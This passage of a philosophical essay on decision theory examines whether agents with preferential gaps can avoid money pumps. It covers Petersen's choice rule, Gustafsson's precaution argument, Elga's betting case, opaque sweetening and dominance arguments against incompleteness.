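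The third proposition remains true, because she never adopts an unacceptable plan. Yet her conduct as a whole matches a plan she would have rejected, which is the weakness Jaffray found in justifiable choice. If she knew she would switch, she could foresee the result and take the ticket. Otherwise she needs a disposition to stay with the particular plan she chose, which the two clauses do not supply. Adding the Conservative Approach would be enough here, because after tails she doesn't prefer B to A.

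### Offers the agent did not foresee

None of the six propositions covers gains that the agent was unaware she could make. If the holidaymaker believes that giving up A leads only to B, DSM lets her keep A. She may then learn that she could have exchanged B for A+. Petersen attributes this loss to her ignorance, since someone indifferent between A and B could have made the same mistake.

For agents who discover new branches as they go, Petersen proposes an extended rule, Global-DSM, under which an agent never picks something if she knew earlier that she could have had something better. Under this rule, as under Thornley's, a holidaymaker who has given up A for B must refuse an unexpected offer of A−, even though she has a preferential gap between A− and B. Petersen calls this kind of restriction on her choices "trammelling", and the worry is that over many such surprises she would come to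 behave like someone with complete preferences.

He proves several limits on it for trees without chance events. If the new branches lead only to results she already knew she could get, she can choose among the acceptable results as freely as before. If new results appear and her preferences are transitive, she can still choose freely among available results that she can't compare with each other, as long as she prefers nothing else to any of them.

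Suppose the possible results fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two results in the same class but no two from different classes. By a further theorem, she may then always choose freely among at least as many results as there are classes. If all mountain holidays formed one class and all city holidays another, she would always be free to choose either the best mountain holiday or the best city holiday.

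Ordinary gaps don't divide options into such classes, so the theorem does not apply to them. A mountain week with 5,000 euros more is comparable with A and may also be comparable with B, because a large enough sum closes the gap, but A and B are not comparable with each other. The guaranteed minimum covers only agents whose gaps no improvement can close.

### Behaving as if the preferences were complete

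John Wentworth objected in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the rule only moves the narrowing to the beginning. As he understands it, the agent somehow picks one of several permissible plans at the start, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He doesn't think it matters that nobody knew in advance which plan the agent would pick, because he cares about what it does afterward.

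Petersen replies with a distinction from Bradley between the choices that an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory, and the one she actually makes. If the holidaymaker picks B from A, A+ and B, an observer can't conclude that she prefers B to A+, because she might pick A+ if she chose again. The observer also can't treat her as indifferent between B and A+, because an indifferent person would always take B+ from A+, B and B+, whereas she might still take A+.

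Both points are sound. Petersen shows that the agent's preferences still have gaps, which matters for predicting what she would do in a new decision problem. Wentworth is right that someone who watches her carry out a single plan may see her do nothing that a person with complete preferences wouldn't. He later asked, more precisely, whether an agent that follows DSM would still show a gap in its *revealed* preferences if it were capable enough and its environment offered enough opportunities to trade. Petersen's theorems make it unlikely that every gap would disappear, but they don't show that a particular gap would remain visible.

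### Avoiding losses and choosing rationally

Petersen describes clause (b) as a partial tie-breaking rule. It applies only among plans that already pass clause (a), so following it never makes the agent choose against her preferences. This makes the rule easy to follow, but doesn't show that rationality requires following it.

As with the Conservative Approach, DSM's force against Gustafsson depends on whether it is a habit or a requirement of rationality. If it is only a habit, it protects the holidaymaker's money but doesn't block Gustafsson's derivation of Precaution. It does block the derivation if rationality requires it, but then it contradicts Decision-Tree Separability. None of the six propositions bears on whether rationality requires DSM.

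The theorems do refute the simpler claim that an agent with preferential gaps must follow plans that are worse by her own preferences. To revive that claim, a critic has to argue that a *rational* agent cannot avoid such plans, and so has to defend Separability or some other principle that DSM violates.

Petersen lists a second paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Petersen starts from Aumann's doubts about completeness and the common view that rationality demands dynamic consistency, and notes that the two may conflict even in mundane decisions where no preference changes. The paper characterises the most permissive choice rule of a certain kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences, a narrower class than the Suzumura consistent agents of the 2023 paper.

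If rationality does demand dynamic consistency, that is a reason to follow a rule like DSM beyond the money it saves. But a cautious agent who keeps A in the single-souring tree also carries out her plan, so consistency alone doesn't favour DSM over caution. A defender of DSM must also claim that rationality should not forbid the holidaymaker a city week she could have chosen at the start, and explain why her comparison at the start should still count once A is gone.

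## Whether options already given up may bear on a present choice

The holidaymaker and her neighbour each have a booking for the week in the city (B). The travel agent offers to swap each booking for the week in the mountains, for a fee of 10 euros (A−). The two have the same preferences, including a gap between A− and B, but the holidaymaker had the mountain week this morning and gave it up for the city, while her neighbour booked the city from the start.

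According to Decision-Tree Separability, what is rational for the neighbour is rational for the holidaymaker, because they can reach the same results from this point. It would not be irrational for the neighbour to take A−, so it would not be irrational for the holidaymaker either. Defenders of gaps who rely on plans or on refused options let the neighbour choose freely but say the holidaymaker should refuse A−, either because she planned to end with B or because she could have had A. Gustafsson needs Separability to derive Precaution, so much of the dispute about completeness depends on whether these two people are in the same position.

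### Lost options as sunk costs

A sunk cost is a cost that nobody can recover, and the usual advice is to ignore it. Someone who finds a film dull shouldn't sit through it because of what she paid for the ticket. Gustafsson applies this advice to lost opportunities. He thinks it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for free, but not necessarily once the free option is gone. After the holidaymaker has given up A, she can't get it back, so ten euros is now the price of a mountain week for her, as it is for her neighbour.

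Appealing to regret doesn't change this. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued that people can avoid money pumps by never paying for something they would regret not having kept for free. Gustafsson answers that the holidaymaker would regret giving up A. But she knows she won't regret taking A− instead of B, so wanting to avoid regret gives her no reason to refuse A−.

The economist Mark Machina gives an example in which lost options seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a coin to either. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Benjamin's chance of winning is gone, yet it seems to explain the mother's new preference. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different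 result from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. On this view, the mother's preference still depends only on what she can bring about now.

Under Separability, the past can change what a result is worth and can be evidence about what someone will do next, but an option does not matter merely because it used to be available. The holidaymaker could try to imitate the mother by claiming that a mountain week is worse for her if she has paid for it needlessly, but that is the Fine-Grained Approach, which Gustafsson rejects.

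### Two bets on the rain

Adam Elga (2010) compares two people of this kind in a parallel dispute about probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* argues that a perfectly rational person has an exact probability for every claim. Elga's opponents think that some evidence is too thin for that. If a stranger has pulled toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, it seems odd to insist on an exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste, and a range seems more fitting.

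Suppose that Sally's probability for rain tomorrow is a range from 10 to 80 per cent, and that someone offers her two bets, one after the other. The dry bet wins her 15 dollars if it stays dry and loses her 10 if it rains. The wet bet wins her 15 dollars if it rains and loses her 10 if it stays dry. The dry bet is favourable if the probability of rain is below 60 per cent, and the wet bet if it is above 40 per cent. Sally's range includes probabilities on both sides of each figure, so she has a preference gap between taking and refusing either bet on its own. But if she takes both, she gains 5 dollars whatever the weather. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person who knew that both bets would be offered would refuse both. He gives no further argument for this premise and simply asks readers to picture someone refusing both.

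A defender of unsharp probabilities might say that when Sally refuses the dry bet, she should plan to take the wet one and then keep to her plan. Elga compares this with a situation where the wet bet is the only one she is ever offered. Sally cares only about money. Her opinion about the rain is the same in both situations, and so are the monetary consequences of taking the wet bet and of refusing it. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take the bet in one situation and leave it optional in the other. Because she cares only about money, she doesn't mind breaking plans, and he thinks a rule against breaking them is about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors.

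Another proposal is that Sally's opinion changes when she acts. Refusing the dry bet narrows her range to 60 to 80 per cent, and she then takes the wet bet. This respects Separability, because her state of mind now differs from that of someone who never had the first offer. But if choices work like this, a person could become confident of rain by putting on a rain poncho, without learning anything about the weather. Elga thinks rationality can't require that.

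In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley who proposed strong maximality) describes Sarah Moss's related view that making a decision involves identifying with one of the exact opinions within one's range. If the same is true of preferences, the holidaymaker who gives up A for B identifies with the scale that favours the city, and she then refuses A− because that scale ranks it below B. Elga's complaint is weaker here because tastes, unlike opinions about the weather, may change without new evidence. But Gustafsson can object that she has avoided losing money by closing the gap in her preferences.

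Bradley raises a different objection, that a good compromise may not come first on any of a person's rankings. The holidaymaker prefers neither A (10 and 5 on her two scales) nor B (0 and 12) to the lakeside week (6 and 9). But if she has to identify with one scale, she can never choose the lakeside week, because A scores higher on the first and B scores higher on the second.

Foresight can also keep Sally from refusing both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not work against people who judge each option by its lowest average payoff across their range of probabilities. If Sally refused the dry bet, she would refuse the wet one too, because at a 10 per cent chance of rain it loses an average of 7.50 dollars. If she took the dry bet, she would add the wet one, because the two together guarantee 5 dollars, while the dry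 bet alone could lose an average of 5. Foreseeing this, she takes both. This rule requires no plan and no memory of lost options. However, it ranks every pair of options, so someone who used it to choose between holidays would no longer choose as if she had a gap in her preferences. Elga notes that the rule also sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information.

Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction would also keep Sally from refusing both bets. If she refuses the dry bet, she may end up with nothing, which is worse than the certain 5 dollars she might get by taking it. If she takes it, nothing she might end up with is worse, at every probability in her range, than something she might have got by refusing. So she must take the dry bet and may then take or refuse the wet one, which is consistent with Separability. Elga's case therefore doesn't rule out unsharp probabilities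 for cautious people who look ahead, although Gustafsson's four-offer pump exploits that kind of caution. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reject Elga's conclusion, arguing that his assumptions are too strong and that someone with unsharp probabilities can choose reasonably over time.

### What present preferences leave open

A cinemagoer who acts on what she paid for her ticket does something she now likes less. The holidaymaker who refuses A− because of what she gave up doesn't go against her preferences in this way, since she has no preference between A− and B. Something other than her preferences has to settle the choice. If she may toss a coin, it is hard to see why she may not take into account what she gave up earlier.

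Bradley develops this thought with a distinction between choosing and picking, which he takes from Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. A shopper facing identical cans of soup has no reason to choose one over another, so she picks. She might take the can whose removal leaves the display symmetrical. The symmetry is hardly a reason to want that can, but it is a sensible enough way to pick one.

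He uses the distinction to solve a puzzle of Brian Hedden's, which also works with the holidays used here. On Monday the holidaymaker must add 10 euros to either the mountain week or the city week, and on Tuesday she takes one of the two. Suppose she adds the money to the mountains. On Tuesday she has to choose between A+ and B, and she has a gap between them. If she takes B, she has missed B+, which she could have had by putting the money on the city. Three claims about this case are attractive but inconsistent:

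- Rational preferences can have gaps.
- Any option that passes the maximality test is permissible.
- It is irrational to put the money on one holiday and take the other.

On Bradley's reading, Elga and Martin Peterson give up the claim that gaps are rational, and Hedden gives up the claim that leaving the money behind is irrational. Bradley instead gives up the claim about permissibility. He thinks that preferences don't determine what is permissible at a gap, and that some ways of picking are more rational than others. The holidaymaker should pick so that her choices fit together over time. Bradley follows Ruth Chang, who wrote of a similar case that the answer depends on "understanding the rationality of choice against a background of other choices".

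Gustafsson holds that when someone has a gap between two options, choosing either is neither irrational nor rationally permitted. This doesn't affect his money-pump argument, which only requires that the choices not be irrational. But it means he agrees with Bradley that the agent's preferences alone don't make taking A− permissible.

Bradley explains why Monday's choice should count on Tuesday by comparing it to an assertion. Someone who asserts a claim is committed to its logical consequences, including those she hasn't noticed. Similarly, someone who puts the money on the mountains is committed to taking the mountains, even if she never made a plan. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who asserts a claim and denies its consequences has said things that can't all be true, while someone who puts the money on the mountains and then goes to the city gives up 10 euros without contradicting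 herself.

Bradley's practical argument is better. The holidaymaker has to pick somehow, so honouring an earlier choice conflicts with none of her preferences. Bradley argues that people who make a habit of this don't end up with something worse than they could have had. He compares the habit to regular exercise, which is good for people even though there may be no strong reason to exercise on a particular day.

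She could protect herself without using her history by settling every gap with the same complete ranking, for instance by always following the scale that favours the mountains. She would then make the same choice as her neighbour with the same habit, and would be safe in decision trees without chance events. But she would choose exactly as someone with complete preferences does. If she instead remembers what she has planned or refused, she can take the mountains on one occasion and the city on another without ending up with a soured version of something she could have had. This is probably the best reason for letting her history bear on her choices.

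It also suggests a reply to Elga. He argues that because Sally's two situations are alike in every respect she cares about, rationality requires the same of her in both. A defender of gaps can agree that her preferences require the same of her in both, which is nothing when the options fall in a gap, but deny that preferences are the only source of requirements. Elga would call any further source mysterious. The defender can answer that the further requirement comes from a preference Sally still has, for more money over less, applied to everything she could have done and not just to the options she has left.

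### A habit or a requirement

Bradley leaves open how strongly a good way of picking favours one option, which might be obligatory or only mildly recommended. The difference is crucial for Gustafsson's argument.

Suppose refusing A− is only recommended for the holidaymaker, so that taking it would not be irrational. This contradicts Separability, which covers every difference in the rational status of options. But Gustafsson's derivation of Precaution needs only a weaker principle, that an option never *becomes irrational* because of results the agent can no longer reach. A recommendation to refuse A− therefore doesn't block the derivation, and neither does a mere habit of refusing it.

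A requirement to refuse A− would block the derivation, but it is harder to support than a permission, because being allowed to let past options settle a choice doesn't imply being required to. A shopper who ignores the symmetry of the soup display isn't irrational, so a defender of gaps has to explain why ignoring the A already given up is worse. She can say that ignoring A leads the holidaymaker from A to A−, which is worse by his own preferences, while ignoring the symmetry leaves the shopper no worse off. Gustafsson agrees that going from A to A− is irrational, but thinks the mistake is giving up A.

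Bradley claims that his view is compatible with Separability if the principle applies to choosing but not to picking. Gustafsson treats picking as a kind of choosing, so a requirement on how the holidaymaker picks would contradict Separability as he uses it.

### Blaming the sequence

Another way to defend gaps is to reject Rational Decomposition and say that neither giving up A nor taking A− was irrational, but that doing both was.

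Rabinowicz's proposed counterexample to that principle is an agent who is undecided between two rankings. Each ranking favours one of the trades, but both put A above A−. In the amended version, she gives up A, confidently but mistakenly believing that she will keep B.

Gustafsson objects that a norm against the sequence alone could never guide anyone. It forbids neither giving up A nor later taking A−, and the holidaymaker never makes a separate decision to do both, so the norm never steers her away from the loss. If the norm does forbid her to complete the sequence once she reaches the second choice, then taking A− is irrational, and the case is no counterexample. Gustafsson allows that there may be requirements of rationality that cover a stretch of time, but he denies that someone could violate one without violating any requirement at some moment.

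Elga uses a similar argument against the proposal that refusing both bets is an irrational sequence of rational choices. Under that proposal, Sally can refuse the wet bet and remain perfectly rational if it was the only bet she was offered, but not if she has already refused the dry one. So a rule about sequences, like a rule about plans, treats her two situations differently.

These arguments make it hard to reject only Rational Decomposition. To have any practical effect at the second choice, the norm must forbid A−, which means rejecting Separability too. Rabinowicz could say that the norm is for judging people rather than guiding them. It could also guide the holidaymaker at the start, when she compares whole plans and decides how to settle the gaps in her preferences. But in his amended case she had already done that and sensibly expected to keep B. The norm gives her no further guidance,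 and calling her irrational seems to add little to saying that she did badly.

Gustafsson also discusses standard cases in which two acts are jointly wrong although neither is wrong alone. Suppose one heater makes a cold room comfortable, but two heaters blow the fuse. While both are off, switching on either would be an improvement, yet switching on both would be the worst thing to do. He argues that this doesn't happen when the choices are made one after the other. Once the first heater is on, it is better to leave the second one off, so switching it on is a mistake. The holidaymaker's case is different because, once she has B, taking A− is not worse by her preferences than keeping B. Her preferential gap means we can't identify the mistaken choice in the same way, so Rational Decomposition needs more support here than in the heater case.

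### Judging a choice by what follows it

Ralf Bader suggested in 2019, much as Gustafsson had in 2016, that giving up A is irrational only if the holidaymaker goes on to take A−. Gustafsson now rejects this because it violates Future-Choice Independence.

The suggestion preserves both Separability and Rational Decomposition, and the holidaymaker can follow it by giving up A only if she will go on to take B. It also blocks Precaution, because refusing B at node 3 of the four-offer pump is not irrational if she later keeps A.

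The difficulty is that whether she acted rationally may remain unsettled for hours. Suppose she gives up A at noon and has until six o'clock to decide about A−. Two people could have the same evidence, preferences and intentions at noon, and one would turn out to have been irrational because of what she did at six. That is reasonable if "irrational" means that a choice formed part of a losing series, but much less reasonable if the word is a criticism of how someone decided, which is how Gustafsson uses it.

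### Only the present moment

Hedden avoids the question of where the irrationality lies. According to Bradley, Hedden holds that every requirement of rationality concerns a single moment, because what it is rational to do should depend only on one's present state of mind. He seems to accept that someone who puts the money on one holiday and takes the other is therefore not irrational.

Hedden's view does not seem to entail Separability, though Bradley says it obviously does. The holidaymaker remembers giving up A, and that memory is part of her present state of mind. A rule against taking anything worse than what one remembers refusing could therefore apply at a single moment and still treat her differently from her neighbour. Separability makes the further claim that such memories are irrelevant.

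Hedden also compares a person's successive selves with the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. There, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Nobody concludes from this that the players are irrational, so perhaps a person's selves aren't irrational either when their choices together lead to a loss. Gustafsson replies that there would be no dilemma if the players had the same preferences. In his money pumps, the agent's preferences never change and each self knows what the earlier ones did, so he expects the selves to coordinate easily.

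This is a good reply about conflict between selves, but it is hard to reconcile with Separability. The holidaymaker's selves agree completely. To coordinate at the gap between A− and B, the later self must take the earlier self's choice into account. If, as Separability implies, she may rationally ignore that choice, then Gustafsson can't expect her to coordinate merely because she is rational.

### Which combinations leave room for gaps

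How we diagnose someone who gives up A for B and then takes A− depends on which of the four premises behind Precaution we reject.

| Rejected premise | Diagnosis | Who takes this view |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Tree Separability | Taking A− was irrational | Those who make keeping to a plan, or DSM, a requirement |
| Rational Decomposition | Only the two choices together were irrational | Rabinowicz |
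| Future-Choice Independence | Giving up A was irrational because she later took A− | Bader, and Gustafsson in 2016 |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Nothing was irrational | Hedden |

The last of these views has a further drawback. If nothing was irrational, then the Principle of Unexploitability is false too, because the holidaymaker paid for a mountain week that she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

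But because the Irrationality of Single Sourings is broader than Unexploitability, someone can reject only part of it. Suppose we condemn the holidaymaker's sequence of choices only when she pays for something she could have kept by refusing every offer. The derivation then still forbids her to give up A in the single-souring pump. In the four-offer pump, however, refusing every offer leaves her with A, and she can get B only by accepting one. If she refuses B and ends with B−, she has not paid for something she could have kept. Precaution therefore no longer requires her to take B at node 3, and she can refuse both fees and go on to A or B.

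This position allows preferential gaps while keeping Separability, Rational Decomposition, Future-Choice Independence and Unexploitability. It also fits Gustafsson's view that passing up a sure gain doesn't prove irrationality. Its defenders have to accept that leaving the 10 euros behind in Hedden's puzzle is not irrational, and that Sally may rationally refuse both bets. They must also reject precautionary backward induction, which Gustafsson supports with a separate argument.

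Someone who accepts all four premises in full can still keep her gaps by rejecting a later step, such as Preferential Invulnerability.

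## Arguments about completeness that need no series of trades

A money pump needs at least two choices, and much of the dispute about it concerns how the earlier choice affects the later one. Other arguments about completeness avoid that dispute because the agent chooses only once, under uncertainty. They show that principles about lotteries that seem hard to deny conflict when an agent has preference gaps. Critics of gaps conclude that preferences must be complete, while defenders have to say which principle is false.

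### Two boxes and a coin

The travel agent has one voucher for the mountain week (A) and one for the city week (B). He flips a fair coin to decide which voucher goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds 10 euros to the second box, whichever voucher it holds. The holidaymaker knows all this, but not how the coin landed, and may take one box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A | B |
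| Sweetened box | B+ | A+ |

Caspar Hare introduced this kind of case, called opaque sweetening, in 2010. If the holidaymaker compares her chances, the sweetened box is clearly better, because it gives her an even chance of A+ or B+, while the plain box gives her an even chance of A or B. But if she compares the boxes state by state, she has a preference gap in each state. After heads she would be choosing between A and B+, and after tails between B and A+. So she knows that she would not prefer the sweetened box if she could look inside.

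Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, state one principle for comparing gambles by the probabilities of their outcomes and another for comparing them state by state. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, the first is at least as likely to give her something she likes at least as much as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Under Statewise Maximality, she may rationally lack a preference for the first gamble over the second if there is no state in which she prefers what the first gives her to what the second gives her, and those attitudes are rational.

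The two principles don't conflict in this way for someone with complete preferences. If she does not prefer the first gamble's outcome in any state, she finds the second's at least as good in every state, so the first gamble cannot offer her better chances. Anyone who finds both principles undeniable therefore has an argument for completeness. Francis and Gustafsson instead argue that if gaps in preference are rational, Statewise Maximality is false and the holidaymaker must prefer the sweetened box.

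Petersen's results for trees with chance events agree with them. On the two scales used earlier, A scores 10 and 5, B scores 0 and 12, and 10 euros add 1. The sweetened box therefore averages one point more than the plain box on both scales, just as the mystery ticket averaged one point more than the plan of taking B after heads and A after tails. Someone who accepts Statewise Maximality has to reject this use of averages.

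### Deferring to a better-informed self

One argument for Statewise Maximality is that people may defer to better-informed versions of themselves. If the holidaymaker is certain that she would not prefer the sweetened box once she saw the contents, it seems she may share that attitude now.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference fails for other attitudes. Suppose one ticket gives her A+ after heads and A after tails, and another does the reverse. She knows that she won't be indifferent between the tickets once she learns how the coin landed, yet she should be indifferent now. She may defer to a preference that she is certain her informed self would have, but a defender of Statewise Maximality has to explain why she may also defer to her informed self's lack of preference when she may not defer to its lack of indifference.

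Another argument is that gambles matter only for what they finally give. The sweetened box cannot give the holidaymaker anything she prefers to what she would have found in the plain one, so a rule that makes her take it seems to go beyond anything she cares about. One way to make this precise is to count a state in a gamble's favour when she prefers its outcome there, and to ignore states where she has a gap. But this leads to trouble with three gambles on a wheel that is equally likely to stop on red, white or blue:

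| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 on red, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 on white, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 on blue. Each pair has gaps on the other two colours. If she ignores the gaps, her preferences are cyclic. Francis and Gustafsson consider these preferences irrational because of the money pump against cycles. They acknowledge that someone might likewise cite the money pumps against gaps, but reply that those pumps need more assumptions.

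They propose instead that any reason to choose a gamble must come from the ways in which its outcomes are better. Suppose the mountains offer quiet and the city offers museums. The holidaymaker has the same chance of quiet with either box, and the same chance of museums, so neither consideration favours either box and the only difference left is the 10 euros.

### An argument for taking the sweetened box

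Francis and Gustafsson also have an argument that doesn't divide holidays into respects. It assumes transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, under which she can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. It also assumes that only chances matter when one outcome is at least as good as the other in every respect she cares about.

Let C now be a week at home with flu, which is worse than either holiday in every respect. By the third assumption, she is indifferent between getting A on heads and C on tails and getting them the other way round. The same holds for B and C. Now consider four gambles on the wheel:

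| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | C | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | C |

Each gamble differs from the next only in that C and one of the holidays swap places, so she is indifferent between neighbouring gambles. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give her C on blue, so she can ignore blue. One gamble then gives her A on red and B on white, and the other gives her the reverse. She must therefore be indifferent about which way round a fair coin assigns the two holidays, even though she has a gap between the holidays themselves.

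The plain box gives her A after heads and B after tails, which is as good for her as B after heads and A after tails. The sweetened box is better than this swapped arrangement in both states, so she must prefer the sweetened box to the plain one.

Someone attached to Statewise Maximality could reject the third assumption, but Francis and Gustafsson point out that if she cares which way round a coin assigns A and B, she must also care which way round it assigns one of them and the flu. She could instead reject transitivity, which they admit may be less compelling if gaps are rational. Both moves seem worse than giving up Statewise Maximality. Opaque sweetening therefore counts against the theories of choice that some defenders of gaps, such as Miriam Schoenfield, have built on that principle, but it doesn't refute gaps themselves.

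### Apples, oranges and Negative Dominance

A defender of gaps who takes the sweetened box may still accept a weaker principle, which Lederman calls Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers lottery *f* to lottery *g*, then she prefers some possible outcome of *f* to some possible outcome of *g*. This principle allows her to prefer the sweetened box, because she prefers A+, a possible outcome of that box, to A, a possible outcome of the plain one.

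Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never change how they compare. For example, an agent must find *f* at least as good as *g* exactly when she finds a coin toss between *f* and *h* at least as good as a coin toss between *g* and *h*.

Lederman's example is a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The pair (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges, and (0, 0) means keeping what she has. She has a preference gap between (0, 0) and each of two trades, (4, −2) and (−2, 4). If she is offered a coin toss between the trades, her average gain is one apple and one orange, which she would certainly like. But she will end up with one trade or the other, and she prefers neither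 to what she has, so Negative Dominance forbids her to prefer the toss.

The natural suspicion is that averaging across different fruits is the mistake. Lederman shows that independence leads to the same result if she averages only within one kind of fruit. With the numbers chosen to fit the example, the proof runs as follows:

1. She is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of gaining or losing four apples. The same goes for four oranges.
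2. By independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and an equal chance of each of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each change adds fruit, so by independence she prefers the new lottery to (0, 0).
4. Two of its outcomes, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, and she is indifferent between an even chance of them and (4, −2). Likewise, an even chance of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) is as good for her as (−2, 4).
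5. By independence again, she prefers an even chance of (4, −2) and (−2, 4) to (0, 0), which Negative Dominance forbids.

The proof doesn't require that she be unable to rank every exchange of apples for oranges. She might accept any trade that brought her at least five of one fruit for each one of the other that she lost, since neither trade in the example offers that much. She also doesn't have to value a gamble by the average amount of fruit it yields. Lederman proves versions for agents who care less about each further apple or dislike risk within one kind of fruit. But the proof applies only if there are both trades losing her apples and trades losing her oranges that she can't rank.

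A defender of completeness can use the result to argue that rationality forbids the consumer's gaps, because it requires both independence and Negative Dominance. Lederman mentions this use but explores a different one, which keeps the gaps and Negative Dominance and rejects independence. He proves that such a theory is consistent. On this theory, a lottery is worth its average only when the agent can compare all its possible outcomes with one another, and Stochastic Dominance, suitably defined, still holds.

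The theory implies, oddly, that the lottery over apples and the lottery over oranges are each exactly as good for the consumer as what she has, but that a coin toss between them is not. The familiar objections to independence rely on cases of people who value safety and pay extra for a guaranteed prize. Lederman doesn't see how valuing safety could explain this failure of independence, and says that it needs a new justification.

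A third option is to keep gaps and independence and reject Negative Dominance, as people usually do when they represent an agent by a set of utility functions and compare averages on each. Francis and Gustafsson defend the rejection with a choice of pay packages. A new employee can take $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both than the fixed package offers. If she values money and days off linearly, she may reasonably prefer the fixed package to the toss, even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the packages she could get from the toss.

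They think Negative Dominance treats the overall ranking of outcomes as if it mattered in itself, apart from the money and free time that produce it. On their view, a lottery could be better because of the money and free time it offers, even though none of its outcomes is better overall. Gustafsson believes that rational preferences are complete, so he is rejecting a premise that would support his own conclusion. Negative Dominance is plausible largely because it holds whenever preferences are complete, and a defender of incomplete preferences can fairly ask why it should hold when they are not.

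### A dominance argument with two people

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance against incomplete rankings of value. They later gave the paper the title *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. Their argument replaces independence with a principle about what is good for people. Suppose that neither the mountain week nor the city week is better for the holidaymaker or her neighbour, that the two weeks are not equally good for either of them, and that someone chooses between two lotteries on their behalf:

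| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| *Apart:* holidaymaker | A | B |
| *Apart:* neighbour | B | A |
| *Together:* holidaymaker | A+ | B |
| *Together:* neighbour | A | B |

In the second lottery, the holidaymaker has an even chance of A+ or B instead of A or B, and her neighbour's chances are the same as before. The second lottery is therefore better overall, by a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. Roughly, a lottery is better if it improves somebody's chances in the sense of Stochastic Dominance, leaves everyone else's at least as good, and doesn't change anyone's chance of existing.

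If A and B are incomparable for each person, then giving both people the mountains, or both the city, seems incomparable with giving one the mountains and the other the city. An extra 10 euros for one of them shouldn't change this. No possible outcome of the second lottery is then better than any possible outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery cannot be better.

We get cycles if we count the second lottery as better than the first after heads on the grounds that the holidaymaker has 10 euros more and her neighbour is not worse off. If the three colours of the wheel in the first table stand for three people, then gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 for one person and worse for nobody, and so on around the cycle. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that a principle of this kind must require the better outcome to be at least as good for everyone, not merely worse for no one.

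They extend the argument to incomparability about whether a person exists, and to comparisons between whole populations. With some further premises, they also argue that if all outcomes are comparable, so are all lotteries over finitely many outcomes with rational probabilities.

Adding up the two people's scores shows where a defender of gaps can resist. Each outcome of the first lottery totals 10 on one scale and 17 on the other. The second lottery totals 21 and 11 after heads, and 0 and 24 after tails. Its averages, 10.5 and 17.5, are higher than the first lottery's totals on both scales, although neither of its outcomes is higher on both. But its mountain outcome beats both outcomes of the first lottery on one scale, and its city outcome beats them on the other.

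Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle that fits this pattern. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ from one completion to another. They think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response for believers in incomparability, especially those who, like Broome, regard it as indeterminacy between complete rankings. Because the weaker principle keeps most of the original's appeal, this response is a smaller concession than it first looks.

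Personal Good is open to doubt too. Egalitarians may reject it because it depends on each person's chances, regardless of how equally people end up. The two principles can also conflict without any incomparability. Suppose there are groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 people and so on, and a device picks a stage at random, with each stage two-thirds as likely as the one before. At the chosen stage, everyone in the earlier groups has a life worth +1, everyone in the next group has a life worth −1, and nobody else exists. Each person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, but the total is always −1. Reversing the signs lowers each person's chance to one-third, but the total is always +1.

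The first lottery is better according to Personal Good, but it is certain to turn out worse for anyone who ranks outcomes by their totals. So the two principles cannot both hold without exception, even if all outcomes are comparable. The example requires infinitely many possible outcomes, so a critic of gaps could restrict both principles to finite cases, but would need an independent reason for the restriction.

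Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about which options are better, whereas completeness is a requirement on preferences. A person could think that one of two holidays must be better for her, or that they must be equally good, and still fail to rank them. To show that her preferences should be complete, a critic would have to add that rational preferences follow the facts about value, or rebuild the argument for one person, perhaps with this summer and next summer in place of two people. Personal Good would then require her to judge each summer's chances separately, and someone who likes variety would have no reason to do that.

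### What the other axioms lose without completeness

Completeness is a premise in Gustafsson's arguments for all the other axioms. His money pump for the strong form of independence also assumes transitivity. His argument for continuity, which he describes as almost a money-pump argument, also assumes transitivity and independence. Continuity requires, roughly, that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some lotteries between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to others.

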